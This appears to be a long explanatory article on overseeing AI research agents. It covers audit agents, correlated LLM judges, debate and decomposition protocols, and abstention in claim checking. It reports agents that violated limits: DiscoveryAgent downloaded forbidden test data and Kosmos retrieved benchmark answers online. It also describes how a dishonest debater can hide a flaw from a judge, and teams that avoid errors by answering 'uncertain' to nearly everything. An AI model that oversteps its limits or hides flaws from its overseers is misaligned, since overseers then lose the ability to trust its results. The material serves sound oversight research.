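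In a 2026 correction, A-Lab's developers acknowledged the concerns about both the identification of the structures and the claims of novelty (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*). They reanalyzed the patterns by hand and reviewers checked the new analysis, according to Briefly's *Author correction an autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

| | Original paper | After the correction |
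|---|---|---|
| Compounds made | 41 of 58 targets | 36 of 57 targets |
| Doubtful identifications | None reported | 4 inconclusive |
| Meaning of "novel" | New materials | New to the prediction platform |
| Title | "…synthesis of novel materials" | "…synthesis of inorganic materials" |

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey, cites the corrected record as good support for automated synthesis, and the manual reanalysis upheld 36 of the 40 successes it considered. The claim of novelty held up much less well. "New to the prediction platform" means that the compound was not in the software's data, and a chemist may have made it decades ago.

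Human specialists find few new materials among such predictions too. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* reports attempts to make 34 predicted materials by melting the ingredients together. Three formed the predicted kind of ordered structure and had not been reported before, and a fourth had a new structure but a known composition. It also warns that a compound missing from the main crystal database may still be in the literature. Yin and colleagues, who mention the A-Lab dispute, suggest linking each claim of novelty to the sample, its diffraction pattern, the database entry and the rule for deciding what counts as new. With those links, an outside chemist could have checked A-Lab's 41 claims one at a time.

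### A correct hypothesis can come from unsound reasoning

An experiment that confirms the agents' hypothesis does not confirm their reasons for it. For example, a drug they proposed may work for a different reason from the one they gave, or they may have picked it by luck.

Someone who only needs a protein binder can test whether it attaches to its target and ignore how Claude arrived at the design. The reasoning matters when the overseer wants to rely on the explanation, for example to choose the next drug. Robin's follow-up experiment found that a drug similar to ripasudil increased the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells. That could be how the drug helps, or it could be a side effect. Testing ripasudil again, however carefully, would not show which, so someone would have to block ABCA1 and see whether the benefit disappears.

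The overseer may also want to know whether the agents' judgment is good enough to decide what to test next. To assess this, the overseer needs the results of all their proposals, because one success could be luck, and the agents must commit to the list before the experiments. Suppose one in ten ideas from ordinary experts works. If the agents list 20 ideas and are no better than those experts, five or more will work only about 4% of the time. The laboratory has to test all 20, including the ones that look unpromising, which costs far more than testing only the favorite.

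## Using AI auditors to inspect AI research

Repeating an experiment takes equipment and time, and reading the record of how a team did its work can take even longer, because the trace and code of a long project may run to millions of lines. An overseer can have an audit agent do this reading. An audit agent is an AI agent outside the research team that searches the team's files and trace for evidence for or against each claim. The overseer then has to find out how often the audit agent is right.

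### What an audit agent does

*DiscoveryAgent* describes a research system, built mostly at Stanford University, that comes with audit agents. The system works in rounds, each testing one hypothesis, and a director agent splits every round into small tasks for its helpers. After each task, the system saves the agents' conversations, the intermediate results and the report so far. It also keeps every version of the code, data and figures, labeled with the task that produced it. An auditor can use these checkpoints to work out what information and files the agents had at any step.

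The auditor works in one of two modes. In read-only mode, it can open and search files but cannot edit them or fetch web pages. In the other mode, it can also run code, for example to reproduce a result, but it has to save its work in a separate folder so that nobody confuses its scripts with the team's.

The auditor needs a narrower question than "Is this paper sound?" In DiscoveryAgent's tests, the auditor received a numbered list of claims and had to label each one supported, misrepresented or uncertain. In ARIS, by Yang and colleagues, a reviewer with no memory of the project compares the manuscript with the raw result and configuration files. It looks for faults such as mismatched settings, arithmetic errors or a score that comes from the best seed. If an earlier stage has found a fault in how the team measured its results, no claim that depends on those results can count as fully supported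 until someone fixes the fault.

A useful finding names the file and the value in it. For the invented team's 87.3%, it could read: "Misrepresented. The released program is configuration 4, and results/config_04.json has an accuracy of 85.0%. The 87.3% comes from results/config_07.json." The overseer can open both files in a minute. Without those references, checking the finding takes about as long as tracing the claim from scratch.

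### Finding 25 corrupted claims

DiscoveryAgent's developers tested how much the trace helps an auditor. They took the final reports of DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a general coding agent that was repeatedly prompted to continue, which had each tried to sort variable stars into seven types. They extracted 50 claims from each report and corrupted 25 of them to make the results look better, then repeated this with other selections of 25, for five sets per system. Some corruptions changed a number or a sample size. Others exaggerated an effect, deleted a caveat, or described a validation that never happened.

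The auditors ran on three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. With DiscoveryAgent's trace, Sol was the strongest, with an average F1 of 0.965, and the other two came close. An auditor that catches 24 of the 25 corrupted claims and raises one false alarm gets about that score. The auditors did worse on the traces of Kosmos and the coding agent, and Terra's and Luna's scores dropped more than Sol's. When Sol had only the reports, its F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent.

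The report-only scores are worse than they may look, because half of the 50 claims were false and an auditor that flagged every claim would have reached an F1 of 0.667. An auditor with an F1 of 0.268 can have caught at most 7 of the 25 false claims. But the low scores may partly reflect caution, since the scoring counted "uncertain" as a miss, and that is a sensible answer from an auditor with no evidence.

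The test measured whether a report matched its trace. If the agents had analyzed the data badly but reported the result faithfully, the claim counted as correct.

### Why scattered evidence defeated the auditors

All three systems left a trace of their work, but the auditors could not always find the relevant part. Kosmos produced 50 separate packages of notebooks, transcripts and other files, and the coding agent left one large folder of logs, code, data and figures.

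| Corruption in the report | Auditors that caught it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| Kosmos: data coverage in one band of light raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | In a file that the data summary only pointed to |
| Kosmos: confusion between two rare types of star cut from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | In a notebook's output, outside the main results table |
| Coding agent: scores for a rare type of star inflated | 7 of 9 | In several summaries that mixed results from different versions of the model |
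| Coding agent: warning deleted that the same data had served to choose the model and to evaluate it | 0 of 3 | Spread across separate experiments |

These examples come from the strongest auditor, so a better model would not necessarily have solved the problem. The deleted warning was probably the hardest to catch because the corrupted report contained no number for the auditor to look up. The auditor had to combine evidence from several experiments to notice that something was missing.

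DiscoveryAgent's developers designed both the winning trace and the test. The corruptions also differed in difficulty between the systems, although DiscoveryAgent kept its lead when the developers adjusted for difficulty as rated by other AI models. Even so, the examples suggest that an overseer could ask for an index linking each reported result to the one file that can confirm or refute it.

### People with and without an audit agent

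In a second experiment, eight machine-learning researchers had an hour each to find errors in a paper about one of DiscoveryAgent's projects. AI models had proposed 75 errors to insert. The developers removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those nobody could be expected to find in an hour, which left 36 in the paper. Four reviewers, chosen at random, had the paper, code, checkpoints and a read-only audit agent. The other four had only the paper and code, and could not use AI tools.

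| Average per reviewer | With an audit agent | Paper and code only |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 8.25 | 5.25 |
| Planted errors found | 3.50 | 0.25 |

The group with an audit agent reported 33 findings, 14 of which matched a planted error, while the other group reported 21, of which 1 matched. Findings that didn't match a planted error could still be correct, since an agent-written paper can have errors that nobody planted.

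The developers say that people with the audit agent found 14 times as many errors as people without it, but the second group's average of 0.25 comes from a single error found by one person. One more would have halved the ratio to seven. There are 70 ways to choose four people out of eight, so even if everyone with the agent did better than everyone without it, chance alone would produce that split one time in 70. The experiment is decent evidence that the audit agent helped, but it doesn't reliably show how much. It also can't separate the benefit of the trace from the benefit of having any AI at all. A third group with an ordinary coding agent and no trace would have helped distinguish the two.

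Even with an audit agent, the reviewers found fewer than one in ten of the 36 errors. The auditors in the first experiment did far better, probably because they had to give a verdict on each claim in a list, while the reviewers had to decide what to ask. An overseer should therefore have the auditor check every claim on the list before asking it anything else.

One reviewer disputed an error that the auditor had flagged, citing a figure as evidence. The auditor recognized that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew the flag. It was right to do so, but models also give in to mistaken criticism, as the agent in CMIP-Forge did. An overseer should ask an auditor for a file reference both when it reports a finding and when it withdraws one.

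### Faults that nobody planted

The audit agents also found real faults. In a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent was told not to use the test data. An auditor traced some stored predictions that the system was using to a download of the test data, and identified the round in which the download had happened. The developers returned to the checkpoint at the end of round 5, blocked the websites involved, and reran the later rounds. Further audits found no more access to the test data. Without the checkpoints, the developers might have had to discard the whole project. Kosmos had retrieved the answers to the same benchmark from the internet, so the developers left it out of that comparison.

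Another audit found a mistake that a search for mismatched numbers would have missed. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent sorted genes into families by the first letters of their names. This put every gene whose name starts with "CD" into one family, although many of them are unrelated. The mistake undermined that round's conclusion.

Nobody has a complete list of the real faults, so nobody knows how many the auditors missed. The closest thing to such a list is the benchmark that Shen and colleagues built for ReAgent, in which people searched 96 repositories for naturally occurring faults. ReAgent's F1 for detecting mismatches between claims and code was 0.69. The task is different, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.965 has several possible causes. One is that a real fault may not contradict the record as clearly as an error that someone planted knowing the record contradicted it.

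### Why most flags can be false alarms

Half the claims in DiscoveryAgent's test were false, far more than an overseer should expect in most papers. Suppose a paper has 200 claims, 10 of them false, and the auditor catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. It flags 9 of the 10 false claims and 19 of the 190 true ones, so only 9 of its 28 flags (32%) are correct.

| Bad claims among 200 | Bad claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
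|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 19 | 32% |
| 40 | 36 | 16 | 69% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The auditor is the same in every row, so a test in which half the claims are bad makes its flags look much more reliable than they will be on a good paper. If DiscoveryAgent's best auditor catches 24 of 25 bad claims and flags 1 of 25 sound ones, it would raise about 17 flags on the paper with 10 bad claims, 7 or 8 of them false alarms.

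The auditor's passes are much more informative. In the first example it passes 172 claims, and only one of them is bad, so a pass lowers the chance that a claim is bad from 5% to 0.6%. The overseer can then read the 28 flagged claims closely instead of all 200. This works as long as nobody treats a flag as proof that a claim is bad, because a team that had to "fix" all 28 would change 19 correct statements.

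### Checking the auditor's findings

Some systems filter the flags before a person sees them. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit in which an auditor agent read programs that grade AI agents' work and reported 723 suspected defects. A second agent, which saw only the finding and the program's code, tried to refute each one. If it couldn't refute a finding, and the finding could be turned into a concrete test, the system ran the test on the real program and confirmed the defect only if the test exposed it. When the auditor was wrong, it had usually exaggerated how serious a defect was rather than invented one. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which looks for errors in published AI papers, uses a second model to recheck each reported mistake and remove false positives.

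People can filter an AI auditor's flags too. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which AI critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic reported fewer such bugs than the critic did alone.

A failed check may also have an innocent explanation. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an agent that tried to reproduce 133 tables and figures from 36 papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference. Each paper's authors had first filled in a checklist of what their code should and could not reproduce. Of the 85 failed checks, 68 gave no reason to contact the authors, but three of the 48 successful checks did, so the overseer can't ignore the successes either. Human reviewers approved every request before it was sent. They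 raised 20 issues with ten papers and eventually closed all of them, although some results remained only partly reproduced.

Auditors also make ordinary mistakes. Dong and colleagues mention that the organizers of a reproduction project at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, declared a paper's result wrong, then withdrew the charge after discovering that they had compared running times in different units.

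Explanations from those being audited can help an AI auditor, but they can also mislead it. In one test, an AI assistant reviewing authors' answers to a conference checklist rated the answers higher when they were more persuasive, even though the papers had not changed. A team of research agents can produce persuasive explanations in seconds. It seems safer to have the auditor record what it finds in the files before it reads the team's account of them.

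### The same papers under a second judge

An LLM judge's verdict can depend on which model is used. To measure this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade the integrity of 30 of the 135 papers from *Into the Unknown*. Claude used the same instructions and questions as the official judge, GPT-6-Astra, but ran in different software with different restrictions on file access.

GPT-6-Astra had passed 6 of the 30 papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. Claude passed 7 that GPT-6-Astra had failed and failed 1 that GPT-6-Astra had passed. On individual questions, the judges agreed 81% of the time, but much of that agreement would happen by chance because most answers are passes. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.38, where 1 means perfect agreement.

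| Developer of the agent that wrote the paper | Papers | Integrity questions failed, GPT-6-Astra | Integrity questions failed, Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The two judges ranked the three groups in the same order. Claude, an Anthropic model, rated OpenAI's agents best, so a judge's bias toward its own developer can't fully explain their lead. Claude was more lenient than GPT-6-Astra with every group, and most lenient with Anthropic's agents. This could be favoritism, but the differences in leniency between the groups were not statistically significant. Nobody has checked the 438 disputed answers to see which judge was right more often.

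Grading the papers again with the same judge would not have revealed the problem. GPT-6-Astra graded every paper four times, and all four gradings agreed on 90% of the questions. Claude Opus 5.5 graded only four of its 30 papers more than once, but on those it gave the same answer at least 98% of the time. An overseer can probably rely on either judge for a rough ranking of several research systems. For accepting or rejecting a single paper, it is better to use both judges and have a person settle their disagreements.

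### When two auditors miss the same errors

A second auditor helps most if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of bad claims. If their misses are independent, they both miss a given bad claim 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of r, the figure is

0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8

Suppose two AI auditors each miss 20% of flawed claims. If their misses were independent, together they would miss 4%. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 8 percentage points, so the second auditor cuts the misses from 20% to 12% instead of 4%. At that correlation, when one auditor misses a claim, the other also misses it 60% of the time.

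Adding a second auditor also increases false alarms. If each auditor wrongly flags 10% of sound claims and the overseer reads everything that either one flags, the 19 false alarms in the earlier example rise to 36 when the auditors' errors are independent, or to about 28 when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests the problem may get worse as models improve.

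Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading another model's answers marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Confidence doesn't reliably reveal errors that models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. The comparison covered only 46 questions, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

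Two studies convert a panel of correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. The standard formula, for n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent judges (10 ÷ 2.8). At that correlation, no panel of any size can be equivalent to more than five. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured 3.51 for a panel of ten and found that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges, and adding judges beyond the first five made almost no difference.

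The judges in these studies mostly gave answers or preferences without files to consult. An auditor that has to open the result file for configuration 4 and read "85.0%" is less likely to repeat another model's mistake. But it can still choose the wrong file, and two similar models may choose the same wrong one.

### Judging one's own work

Models can also be biased toward their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models judge whether code was correct and whether actions were risky. The models were more lenient when the code or action appeared in their own earlier turn of the conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Merely telling a model that it was the author did not have this effect.

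Auditing in a fresh session is an easy precaution, though it made little difference in Song's experiment. It removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but the model still misses the same kinds of errors.

A preference for related models is harder to measure. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of LLM judges, explains that a judge may score its own family's work highly because the work is better. Researchers can separate bias from quality by using tasks with a known right answer, but few research papers have one.

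### Choosing and testing an auditor

The safest choice is a capable auditor from a different developer than the team's models. In Song's experiment, two reviews by the same model had 52% of their findings in common, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. But the weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored slightly lower than the original model reviewing its own work in the same conversation. Changing the method may help more than changing the developer. For example, an overseer could pair a language model with the claim checker described earlier, which does not use a language model.

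The overseer should test the auditor before relying on it, for example by planting 20 errors in a copy of the paper and counting how many the auditor finds. The errors should resemble the ones that agents make, such as a score from the wrong configuration, a deleted caveat, or a report of ten seeds when the team ran nine. A model other than the auditor should plant them, as in DiscoveryAgent's test, where Claude corrupted the claims and GPT-5.6 audited them. If the auditor finds 16 of the 20, its detection rate is probably between 56% and 94%, which is imprecise but enough to rule out a useless auditor. The copy should also contain plenty of claims that the overseer knows are sound, so that the test can reveal false alarms.

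The auditor should give a file reference for every pass as well as every flag. A simple program can then confirm that each file exists and contains the value being checked. A person still has to judge whether it is the right file, but only has to read one line to do so.

Finally, a person should review a sample of the claims the auditor passed. In the example where one of the 172 passed claims is bad, a random sample of 30 has only a 17% chance of including it. But if the auditor had caught only 5 of the 10 bad claims, a sample of 30 would have a 61% chance of including at least one of the five it missed. Sampling is therefore better for detecting a poor auditor than for finding the last error. The overseer should personally check the claims that the main conclusion depends on, even if the auditor passed them all.

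## Debate and decomposition for claims the overseer cannot judge

An overseer may find the right file and still be unable to judge it, because evaluating a control experiment or a long derivation may take years of training or more weeks than the overseer has. Scalable oversight methods let people supervise work they could not check unaided. One such method is weak-to-strong supervision, the subject of Anthropic's nine-agent experiment. Debate and decomposition apply more directly to a finished paper. In debate, AI agents attack each other's arguments in front of a judge. Decomposition splits a claim into parts that a person can check.

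### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic protocol:

1. Two AI agents receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true, useful information.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

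Debate was designed as a training game. An agent that plays it many times should learn to answer honestly, because a lie gives the opponent something to attack. An overseer can also stage a debate about an existing paper.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debate can be short, because an agent needs to expose only one flaw and the judge follows only one line of argument.

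Suppose a team reports that a new compound slows the growth of tumor cells by 40%, and the overseer knows no cell biology. One agent defends the result by pointing to the growth curves. A second agent objects that the team dissolved the compound in a solvent that harms cells, so the comparison is fair only if the untreated cells got the solvent too. The defender agrees and says that the untreated cells did get it. The opponent replies that the plate map, a file listing what went into each well of the dish, shows no solvent in the 12 wells of untreated cells. The overseer can settle this disagreement by reading those 12 entries.

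Both agents accepted that the solvent harms cells, even though the defender had a strong reason to dispute it, so the overseer did not have to work this out. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the agents run on similar models, which tend to share errors.

### What a limited judge can decide

To see how far debate could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a program can solve the problems in a class called P. If one agent gives it an answer to check, it can handle the class NP, which includes problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. In a debate, the first agent wins if

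there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(question, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

Here x₀ is the first agent's opening statement, x₁ is the reply, and so on. With perfect play and a polynomial number of statements, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

Counting the prime numbers below a trillion shows how debate works. The judge can check whether one number is prime but can't check a trillion. The first agent states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is false, and the second agent identifies a false one. The first agent then splits that half in the same way. After 40 halvings, the agents disagree about a single number, and the judge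 checks it.

The judge may not have to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes cross-examination, in which one agent writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step it says is wrong. If the computation is a circuit of s logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) bits to locate the disputed gate and 3 more for its claimed output and two inputs. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits in total.

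These theorems assume that the agents play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues treat their result as an analogy, and they list several ways human judges could fall short of this ideal. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Many scientific conclusions also depend on combining several pieces of weak evidence, which is hard to do while following a single line of argument.

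### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate also assumes that an honest agent can find the flaw in a false argument. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports tests with human debaters and judges in which the honest debater often could not. A dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument and had no fix for it.

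An honest agent can lose a debate even when it knows that its opponent's argument is wrong. Suppose a dishonest agent claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both agents can use a fast test to learn that the claim is false. The dishonest agent divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. To win, the honest agent has to pick a range that does, but it loses because nobody knows a practical way to factor such a number. Something similar could happen with a 200-step data analysis whose conclusion contradicts well-established results.

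One remedy is to keep the argument whole. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which an honest agent can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. But the agents have to write out the full argument in a form that people could check, which is hard for a large project.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting and change what the second agent has to do:

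1. The prover divides its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The agents repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer.
5. In each round, the prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it got the direction right, and loses points if it got it wrong.

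Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither agent can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true but says that one is false, so the main claim fails. The prover then has to find a mistake in these estimates. It will probably pick a true subclaim, for which 90% is only ten points too low. If it hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The estimator can therefore compete with the prover without finding the flaw.

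The paper proves that an honest estimator can do well on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. It also proves that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. The number ρ measures stability. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong.

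For example, suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. Then ρ is 4, so a 2% chance of error in each study creates at most an 8% risk that the conclusion is wrong. If the conclusion instead depends on ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10 and the risk can reach 20%. The protocol rejects arguments that are too delicate, including some correct ones. A long mathematical proof is about as delicate as an argument can be, so a proof checker suits it better.

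In practice, the guarantees also require limiting each round to a few subclaims, because the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each one added. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed the mistake.

### Tests with human judges

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a program to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels and used it as the judge. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to its false answer in advance, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time.

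Later studies used texts and usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for one answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews these studies. In 2022, short debates did not help. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. An overseer who already has the team's files is closer to this last case.

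Two recent studies asked people to judge factual claims before and after reading an exchange. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used little-known topics in science and technology, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. In their main debate condition, each person read one debate and chose between a true claim and a false one. Each side made three statements of up to 100 words.

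| Accuracy of human judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies and consultancy did not. The 16-point gain in the second row needs some caution, though, because the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and had more room to improve. Its final score was nine points higher, but the percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the gap could easily be chance. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than a coin toss.

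Using several judges seems to help. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate added no measurable benefit. Confident judgments were also right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 75% of post-debate judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3% of all post-debate judgments. However, only 27.6% of the judgments were that confident.

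A debater's style can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to include jargon, padding, logical fallacies or heavy repetition of an early impression. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right, though no single style had a significant effect on its own. The overall effect may be smaller with ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

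### Tests with AI judges

An overseer with hundreds of claims to check might want a cheap AI model to judge the debates, but results for AI judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's judging accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with consultancy in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In the debates, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancies, the first model argued for its own answer without a critic. Researchers never assigned a model an answer to defend, which makes this a fairer baseline than consultancies that force the AI to argue for a falsehood half the time.

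Debate helped in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judge's F1, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, rose by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to rely on its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a debate, an overseer can use problems with known answers to test whether the critic spots errors better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

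Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique. Rebuttals may matter more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra round helped when the judge was a weakened model, but preliminary tests showed no advantage with a standard judge.

The agents can also cooperate to resolve a disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with two models that disagreed about a difficult exam question. The models looked for the specific premise or step behind their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weaker models that judged the result were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate.

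The method assumes that the models cooperate honestly, and its analysis covers cases where at least one of them starts with the right answer. An overseer checking a team's work can't assume either condition holds. If both models settle on the same wrong answer, the judge will usually accept it.

### Splitting a claim into parts

Unlike debate, decomposition does not need an opponent. Irving and colleagues describe a version called amplification, in which a person breaks a question into subquestions, an AI answers them, and the person combines the answers. The AI can break down each subquestion in the same way, so a large question becomes a tree of small ones.

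The claim about the tumor cells might become four questions. Did the treated and untreated cells get the same solvent? Were the cells the type of tumor cell the paper names? Did the person or program that counted them know which wells had the compound? Is the 40% difference larger than the usual variation between identical wells? The overseer could answer the first question from the plate map and the second and third from the laboratory's records, and could send the fourth to a statistician.

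The claim could be false even if all four answers are favorable. For example, the compound might loosen cells from the dish, so that a rinse washes them away before anyone counts them. The list needs a fifth question about this, but someone who knows no cell biology would not notice that it is missing. Debate has an advantage here, because the opponent can win by raising the missing question.

Errors can also enter when the overseer puts the answers back together. For example, two answers may both be true, but only at different doses. Some parts may also be no easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that parts of a hard research question can require judgment on which experts disagree. Decomposition still helps if people judge each part more accurately than they would judge the whole, but nobody knows how often that holds for such research.

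Small mistakes add up across the parts, as they do across the statements in a Kosmos report, but extra checks on each part can reduce the risk. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person accepts an AI's claim only after it has passed a series of checks. The procedure tracks two error rates: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. If together these give a false claim a 25% chance of passing any one check, its chance of passing three independent checks is 1.6%, whereas having the same person reread the same file three times would reduce the risk much less.

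*Recursive Oversight Decomposition* (2026) adapts the idea to scientific claims. Earlier decomposition methods suit tasks whose results are easy to verify, but a scientific claim may depend on a hidden assumption or hold only under narrow conditions. The proposal therefore adds criteria for "Scientific Completeness", which are meant to expose such problems. The overseer examines how the evidence was divided as well as the final answer.

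It also proposes "ensemble decomposition" to reduce the bias of any one model. If several models split the tumor claim separately, at least one might include a question about the rinse, though all of them could omit it. The proposal describes experiments in formal mathematics and biology to test the framework but reports no results, so there is no evidence yet that the criteria would catch a missing question.

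### When "uncertain" hides the errors

A system that checks claims can avoid mistakes by declining to answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested a system that splits scientific claims into minimal conditions and checks the evidence for each. Switching off its parts one at a time showed that the option to abstain did the most to control errors.

*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, shows how this can go wrong. It tested whether teams of agents that propose, criticize and try to refute claims make fewer false discoveries. The tests used five AI models and covered biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgments of whether an idea was new. The main measure was the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false.

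Many of the teams avoided false discoveries largely by answering "Uncertain". They also failed to accept many true claims. In many conditions the false discovery rate was undefined, because a team that accepts nothing has a rate of zero divided by zero. The table uses invented counts for 100 claims, of which 25 are true and 75 false.

| Team | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | "Uncertain" | False discovery rate | Share of true claims accepted |
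|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides most cases | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20% | 80% |
| Rarely commits itself | 2 | 0 | 90 | 0% | 8% |
| Never commits itself | 0 | 0 | 100 | Undefined | 0% |
| Accepts everything | 25 | 75 | 0 | 75% | 100% |

The second team has a false discovery rate of zero but is almost useless, because the overseer would still have to investigate 90 claims, including most of the true ones. The first team makes some mistakes but settles most of the claims.

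Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o erred toward caution in the benchmark, while GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. A model that accepts everything has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims in the test, as in the last row, so the 0.75 may reflect the mix of claims more than the model's judgment. Having a model repeatedly refine its own work raised the rate for every model tested, which is a bad sign for research teams that revise a paper until their own critic approves it.

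The false discovery rate also has more than one definition. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) defines it as the share of wrong verdicts among all the cases an AI judge decides, including rejections. Suppose the first team in the table rejected 65 claims and 3 of them were true. It then made 8 errors in 90 decisions, a rate of 9% by this definition and 20% by the other.

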